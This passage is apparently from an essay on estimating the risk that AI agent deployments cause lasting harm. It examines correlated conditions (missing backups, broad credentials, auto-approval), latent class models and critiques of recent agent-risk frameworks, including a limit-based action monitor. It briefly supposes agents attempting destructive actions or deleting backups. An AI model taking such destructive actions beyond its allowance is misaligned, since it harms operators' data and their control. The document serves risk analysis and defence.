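Where nobody has such data, experts can estimate the probability of each link in the chain. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for cyberattacks by criminals using AI. They divided each type of attack into steps and asked experts how likely each step was to succeed if the previous one had succeeded. The work is slow. One ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, and only nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. The team also used language models as simulated experts to cover nine scenarios.

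Asking only about the previous step is a shortcut, because the exact formula conditions on all the earlier ones. Murray and colleagues justify it by pointing out that the attack fails if any step fails. That isn't enough in general. The shortcut is exact if success in one step implies success in all the earlier steps, as in an attack that must proceed in order. Deployment conditions have no such order, since an operator can have broad credentials whether or not a backup is missing. In Example B, the shortcut gives

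> 0.0495 × 0.648 × 0.648 = 0.0208

when the true figure is 0.0256. This is 19% too low, a small error compared with the 211-fold error from assuming independence. It can be larger, though. In the earlier example of two coins that both land heads and therefore match, the shortcut gives 1/8 instead of 1/4.

Murray and colleagues also avoid the state-of-knowledge error described earlier, at least between experts. Each run of their simulation takes all its inputs from one expert, so a pessimist's estimates for different steps stay together. Averaging the experts' estimates for each step before running the simulation would lose that link.

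### Hidden groups and direct counts

Analysts often suspect that careless and careful operators exist but can't tell them apart in advance. A *latent class model* can be used to infer such hidden groups from joint data. It assumes that the conditions are independent within each group, and fitting it means finding the group sizes and rates that best reproduce the observed combinations. With enough data from Example B, it should recover the approximate sizes and rates of the careless and careful groups.

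Three conditions are barely enough to fit a model with two groups, which has seven unknowns: the size of one group and three rates for each group. A table of three yes/no conditions also contains seven independent numbers, so no data are left over to check the model's assumptions. A fourth condition, such as whether the agent runs in a sandbox, would give 15 numbers for nine unknowns. Pairwise data on three conditions provide only six numbers, too few to determine the model.

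The groups may also reflect how researchers collected the data. In DSIT's survey, for example, respondents who answered "don't know" could wrongly appear as a careless group in a latent class model.

*CENTRY* (2026) also infers hidden states from observed behaviour, but it does so to estimate how much risk comes from one AI system's data, hardware and models, rather than to find groups of operators.

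Direct cross-tabulation needs the fewest assumptions. Researchers check each deployment in a random sample for all three conditions and count how many have all three. In a sample of 1,000, they would expect about 10 such deployments if the conditions in the worked example were independent, and about 25 if the ratio were 2.6. They would nearly always see the difference in a sample of that size, but could easily miss it in a much smaller one. Even if they found no such deployments among 300, the true share could still be as high as about 1%.

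Researchers can use the same records to weight each deployment by its number of sessions or the value of its data, whereas a simple average counts every deployment equally.

### Checking the largest possible error first

Before collecting joint data, an analyst should calculate how wrong the independent estimate could be. The largest possible understatement is 1 divided by the product of the two most common conditions' rates:

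> 1 / (0.27 × 0.30) = 12.3

That is close to the tenfold uncertainty that engineers usually accept in layer of protection analysis. If the analysis needs only that much accuracy, multiplying may be tolerable, provided the analyst states that the product is probably too low. Multiplying isn't tolerable for rarer conditions. If each condition had a rate of 5%, the true figure could be 400 times the product.

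If the true rate of missing backups were 24% instead of 12%, perhaps because agents can delete many of the backups that businesses report, the estimate and the ceiling would both double, so the largest possible ratio would stay at 12.3.

Whether this error matters also depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator would act if 100,000 deployments suffered more than 500 cases of lasting harm a year. The ceiling is 300, so the regulator needs no joint data. If the threshold were 10 cases, the estimate of 24 that assumes independence would exceed it, and only strong negative association could reverse the decision. If the threshold were 100, the decision would depend on how strongly the conditions cluster, so joint data would be worth collecting.

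### Recent frameworks for agent risk

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists the difficulty of modelling links between the steps of a scenario as one of the main obstacles to quantifying AI risk. Several recent frameworks that quantify agent risk only partly account for these links.

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, calculate a risk score for each way an agent could fail:

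> risk = frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification / control effectiveness

*Reachability* is how exposed the path is to an attacker, *exploitability* is how feasible the attack is, and *amplification* is how far the harm spreads. *Control effectiveness* is the chance of catastrophe without the controls divided by the chance with them. In the paper's example of a warehouse robot, this ratio is 1.527 and the chance with controls is 0.506, which implies a chance of about 0.77 without them.

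The formula gives the robot a score of 2,563,283. Karim and colleagues also ran 5,000 simulations with uncertain inputs, and the average score was 2,553,038, or 0.4% lower. The score is not in dollars or any other unit of loss, and is meant only for comparison.

This close agreement does not show that the factors are independent. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the five factors in the numerator as independent, and the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages. A simulation that assumes independence should therefore agree with the formula even if the real factors are dependent.

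The spread of the simulated scores gives a rough idea of how much correlation could change the average. One score in 20 exceeded 6.77 million, about 2.65 times the average. If the scores follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve, and the five factors contribute equally to the spread, then a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of every pair of factors would raise the average score by about 80%. Karim and colleagues are more careful about links between controls. They multiply the effects of separate controls only as an approximation and say analysts must model overlapping controls together.

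A second framework, *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), does not need a joint probability because it limits what an agent does during a task instead of estimating harm across deployments. It tracks the agent's total tool calls, its calls that change data or contact third parties, and the amount of text it processes. Each has its own limit, set by default at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs of similar tasks. When the agent reaches a limit, the system holds the agent's next action and prompts it to reconsider.

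Dependence still affects how often this system interrupts harmless work. Each limit would stop about 5% of ordinary runs. If the three quantities were independent, about 14% of ordinary runs would reach at least one limit (1 − 0.95³). If the same long runs reached all three, only 5% would. Long runs probably use more of all three quantities, so the true figure is likely to be below 14%. Clustering helps here because reaching any one limit triggers an interruption, whereas lasting harm requires all the conditions together.

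Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use a partly conditional formula. Expected loss is the probability of a failure, times the probability that a failure causes harm at the system's level of automation, times the average loss when harm occurs. Their example is a lender whose model fails in 3% of decisions. With high automation, 85% of failures cause harm, at an average cost of $50,000:

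> 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per decision

With human review, only 15% of failures cause harm and the figure drops to $225. The arithmetic is right for a single system, but the formula assumes the same failure rate at every level of automation, which causes problems when an analyst averages over many systems.

Suppose half of a group of lenders use high automation and half use human review. If every system fails 3% of the time, the average loss is $750 per decision. Now let the highly automated systems fail 5% of the time and the others 1%. The average failure rate is still 3%, and multiplying the averages still gives $750. The true average is

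> (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.01 × 0.15) / 2 × $50,000 = $1,100

Srivastava and Sah discuss this possibility in the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Heavy automation may have discouraged the firm from testing its software properly, which would have raised both probabilities together.

Their own calculation for Knight Capital has a different problem. They divide the loss of $440 million by 0.9 × $500 million and conclude that each software deployment had a 98% chance of failing. This treats the loss from one disaster as the average loss over all deployments, including those that went well, and one disaster is not enough to estimate how often deployments fail.

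*Recursive Governance* (2026) maps which of an organisation's agents depend on each other's output. It raises an agent's risk score by a fixed 15 points for failed upstream agents and 5 for blocked ones. These penalties account for the spread of failures, but points on a score can't be converted into a joint probability. The map also leaves out links between agents that share a careless owner but don't use each other's output.

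### Estimates for a single operator

An operator with one deployment can check each condition instead of relying on population averages. They can try restoring a backup to a separate machine, list everything the agent's token can do, and read the approval settings. They will still be uncertain how often the agent will attempt something destructive and whether the existing safeguards will work.

Clustering still matters when an operator has checked only some of the conditions. In Example B, about 5% of all deployments have auto-approval. But the rate is 80% among those with a missing backup and broad credentials, because nearly all of them belong to the careless group. An operator who finds those two conditions should therefore expect to find auto-approval as well.

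These checks are more reliable than memory, as Jer Crane's experience at PocketOS showed. A company with hundreds of deployments can run the same checks on all of them or on a random sample and produce its own cross-tabulation.

### What vendors, insurers and surveys could publish

A cross-tabulation of three conditions contains only eight counts, and none of them identifies a customer if each covers enough deployments. A company that already publishes the three separate rates would only have to add the share of deployments with all three conditions. This weakens two objections companies may raise, that joint data are private and that they are expensive to collect.

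Anthropic has already published the share of users with broad permission rules and the share of sessions that start in bypass mode. It could also count how often these conditions occur together with a disabled sandbox.

Anthropic has also tested a way for outsiders to study its usage data without reading conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with the evaluation organisation METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each wrote questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only totals and short descriptions of groups of conversations, with small groups and small overlaps between groups removed. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed.

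The same system could check whether an agent had access to live data, whether a human was approving its actions, and whether a backup existed. If the minimum group size were 100 conversations, removing smaller groups from a sample of 250,000 would hide only combinations rarer than one in 2,500. However, Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which would hide more.

Other limits are more serious. The pilot excluded business plans and customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's API, so it would miss most enterprises. Backups also rarely come up in conversations. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to give an answer even when a conversation contains little evidence, so researchers would need to include a "cannot tell" option.

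Hosting companies know more about backups and tokens but often can't see how an agent asks for approval. A company such as Replit, which provides both the agent and the database, could probably observe all three conditions among its own customers. When different companies provide the agent and the database, a coding tool could ask for permission to check the settings on the user's computer and report only which of the eight combinations of conditions it found.

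The tool could protect individual users further by adding random noise. Suppose it reports the true combination half the time and otherwise picks one of the eight at random. No single report would then reveal much about a user, but researchers could correct the total:

> true share = 2 × reported share − 1/8

If 2.5% of deployments had all three conditions, 7.5% of reports would show all three. With 100,000 reports, the corrected figure would be accurate to about a third of a percentage point. The sample would still leave out people who refused permission, and they might differ from the rest.

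Insurers could collect joint data by asking about all three conditions on one application form and later comparing the answers with claims. Srivastava and Sah propose that insurers set prices partly by how likely a failure is to cause harm, and that incident reports record how automated a system was when it failed. They also call for recording near misses and the number of deployments that incidents come from.

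Survey teams could begin by counting overlaps in the answers they already have, which would take almost no work. DSIT asked 2,112 businesses about both backups and admin rights. Ignoring the survey's weights, about 68 of them would lack both controls if the two gaps were independent, but the number could be as high as about 250. Measuring all three conditions would need new questions for businesses that use agents, and a larger sample. About 21% of the surveyed businesses, or roughly 440, had adopted AI tools of any kind. Even if all of them ran agents, only about 11 would have all three conditions at a joint rate of 2.5%, compared with about four under independence.
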